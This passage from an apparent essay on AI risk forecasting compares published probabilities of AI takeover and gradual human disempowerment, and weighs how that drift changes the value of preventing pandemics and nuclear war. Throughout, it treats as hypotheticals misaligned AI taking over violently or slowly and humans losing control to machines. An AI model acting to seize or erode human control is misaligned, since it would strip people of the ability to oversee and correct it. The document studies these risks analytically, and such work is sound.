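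Christiano put the chance that most humans die in those ten years at 20 percent. If all of those cases count toward his 46 percent chance of an irreversibly bad outcome, most people survive in the other 26 points. A forecaster asked only whether civilization recognizably continues might wrongly classify many of those cases as middle outcomes. But someone who started with the 46 percent and then added the drift would be counting it twice, because the 46 percent already includes the outcomes it could produce, such as a permanent dystopia or the kind of slow takeover Christiano has described. He regarded all these numbers as very rough, and said he might answer 50 percent one day and 66 percent the next.

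News reports can omit these distinctions. Al-Sibai's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse* covered a podcast on which Christiano gave a 10 to 20 percent chance of an AI takeover with many or most humans dead. A reader could see 46, 22 or 20 percent quoted as Christiano's estimate of "doom" without learning that each is the probability of a different outcome.

The definition matters even more to Duvenaud's estimate. He gave a 70 to 80 percent chance of doom by 2100, meaning that almost everything he values has been destroyed, though people might still be alive. He counts it as doom if competition replaces humanity with other beings, even fairly interesting ones. When Wiblin asked what the figure would be if a lively future full of such beings counted as good, Duvenaud lowered it to between 5 and 10 percent. The remaining risk was that a single stable power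 would fix the wrong values in place. His expectations about what would happen hadn't changed, so the drop of at least 60 points came entirely from changing what counted as a good future.

Wiblin's published summary of the interview includes the 70 to 80 percent figure in its account of the argument but omits the lower one. It describes doom as the destruction of "much" of what humanity values, whereas Duvenaud had said almost everything he himself values. The higher figure also depends on competition defeating any attempt to control it at the highest level, and Duvenaud said nobody should take his view on that very seriously.

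If doom were equally likely every year from the interview until 2100, a 75 percent chance of it would correspond to a hazard rate of about 1.8 percent a year. But we can't simply use that figure as the rate of drift in the arithmetic above. Duvenaud thinks the most likely future begins with gradual disempowerment and ends with a failure of alignment or some other faster takeover. A forecaster who had already set aside 20 percent for takeover and then applied Duvenaud's rate to everything else would count many of the same scenarios twice.

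### What Davidson's guess implies

Tom Davidson's guess in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives the smallest correction. He thought extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misalignment was about ten times as likely as everyone losing control with alignment solved. Metaculus users give AI-Dystopia and Paperclipalypse, which are rough stand-ins for those two dangers, a combined probability of 41 percent. A tenth of that is about 4 points. Even if all 4 came out of the middle outcomes, their total would fall only from 64 to 60 percent.

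Peter Wildeford's forecast for 2100 leads to an even smaller change. He gave 13 percent to a rogue AI or an AI-built dictatorship and 73 percent to a world broadly like the present. A tenth of the 13 percent is 1.3 points, which would lower the 73 percent to 71.7 percent.

Davidson's ratio, however, covers only part of the drift. It leaves out power concentration and a gradual loss of control to misaligned machines, the second of which he counts among the catastrophes caused by misalignment. A forecaster who pictured a sudden revolt when estimating the chance of a rogue AI may also have left out the gradual loss of control, and if so would need to add it.

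How much a forecaster should revise because of the drift therefore depends on what the forecast already counted. Someone like Christiano, who explicitly counted irreversible mistakes that most people survive, has little reason to revise. Someone who counted only extinction and violent takeover, and only up to 2050, should revise by much more than Davidson's 4 points. Most of that revision should come from gradual misalignment and the years after 2050, which such a forecast would have left out.

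### Pandemics and nuclear war in a muddled world

People who try to prevent pandemics and nuclear war often do so partly because the worst of these could end humanity. If humans are going to lose control of the future anyway, preventing extinction may preserve less than it seems to.

Suppose an engineered pandemic has a 5 percent chance of ending humanity this century, and that if humanity escapes it, people have a one in three chance of eventually losing control. Suppose also that only a future under human control has lasting value. The chance of such a future is then 95 percent of two thirds, or 63.3 percent. Eliminating the pandemic risk raises it to 66.7 percent, a gain of 3.3 points. If human control were certain to last, the gain would be 5 points, so the drift reduces the long-term value of eliminating the risk by a third. If the chance of losing control were three in four, the drift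 would reduce that value by three quarters.

The reduction is smaller for anyone who thinks that life without human control could still be good. If such a future is worth half as much as one under human control, eliminating the pandemic risk gains the equivalent of 4.2 points. Someone who thinks a kind guardianship is almost as good as self-government, or who expects the drift to be reversible, has hardly any reason to change priorities.

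The drift also doesn't lower the value of the lives that prevention saves directly. A pandemic that killed 100 million people in 2040 would be just as terrible for them and their families whatever happened to human control in 2100. Most pandemics, and probably most nuclear wars, would leave many survivors, so much of the reason to prevent them doesn't depend on the distant future.

A risk of extinction likewise lowers the value of protecting human control, since people must survive to exercise it. In the same example, halving the chance of losing control would gain almost 16 points, far more than eliminating the pandemic risk. But these gains don't reflect how hard each would be to achieve. People know how to build vaccine factories, but nobody has yet shown how to halve the chance of losing control.

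Preventing a catastrophe may also protect human control, because a catastrophe could speed up delegation to AI. A pandemic kills or isolates workers but leaves machines intact. After the Black Death, surviving labourers could demand higher wages because landowners had nobody else to work the fields. An employer who lost a third of the staff in 2040 could replace them with AI, and much of what those workers knew would be lost. A health ministry with only hours to allocate hospital beds might let software decide and then never return those decisions to people.

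If a pandemic raised the yearly chance of losing control from 1 to 2 percent for ten years, the chance over the whole decade would rise from about 10 to 18 percent. Someone who worried only about the drift would then have a reason to fund vaccines.

The threat of war could have a similar effect. In one of Barak's scenarios, job losses turn the public against AI, and then terrorists use it in a serious but not catastrophic attack. The American government panics and keeps all new models off the market, so only the developers and the national security agencies have the best AI. China begins a secret programme of its own. Each side fears the other, and eventually one believes it has a large but temporary advantage and is tempted to strike first. By that point, armed forces would have strong reasons to delegate decisions to AI, and the public would know little about what they had delegated.

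An actual nuclear war could stop delegation for years by destroying power grids and chip factories, but it would not secure human control. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the institutions and infrastructure that help people prevent a disaster may be the same ones they need to recover from it. Survivors without courts, universities or working ministries would struggle to govern AI when someone rebuilt it.

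Smaller disasters could raise or lower the risk of disempowerment. An accident that people blamed on AI might lead to strict limits on what it may decide, as some forecasters expect. Barak is less sure that people would respond in time. He notes that governments reacted quickly to COVID-19 but slowly to climate change, and thinks AI's dangers may be more like climate change because they are diffuse and politically contested.

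The choice of method matters too, since a measure against one danger can make another worse. Reserving the most capable models for governments and trusted companies might keep them from terrorists, but Barak worries that it would concentrate power. He recommends early detection of new viruses, rapid vaccine production, better protective equipment and screening of orders for synthetic DNA, none of which has that drawback. Automated warning systems might reduce the chance that a tired officer mistakes a flock of birds for a missile. But if officers stop learning to read the radar themselves, nobody will be able to tell a president whether the system is right.
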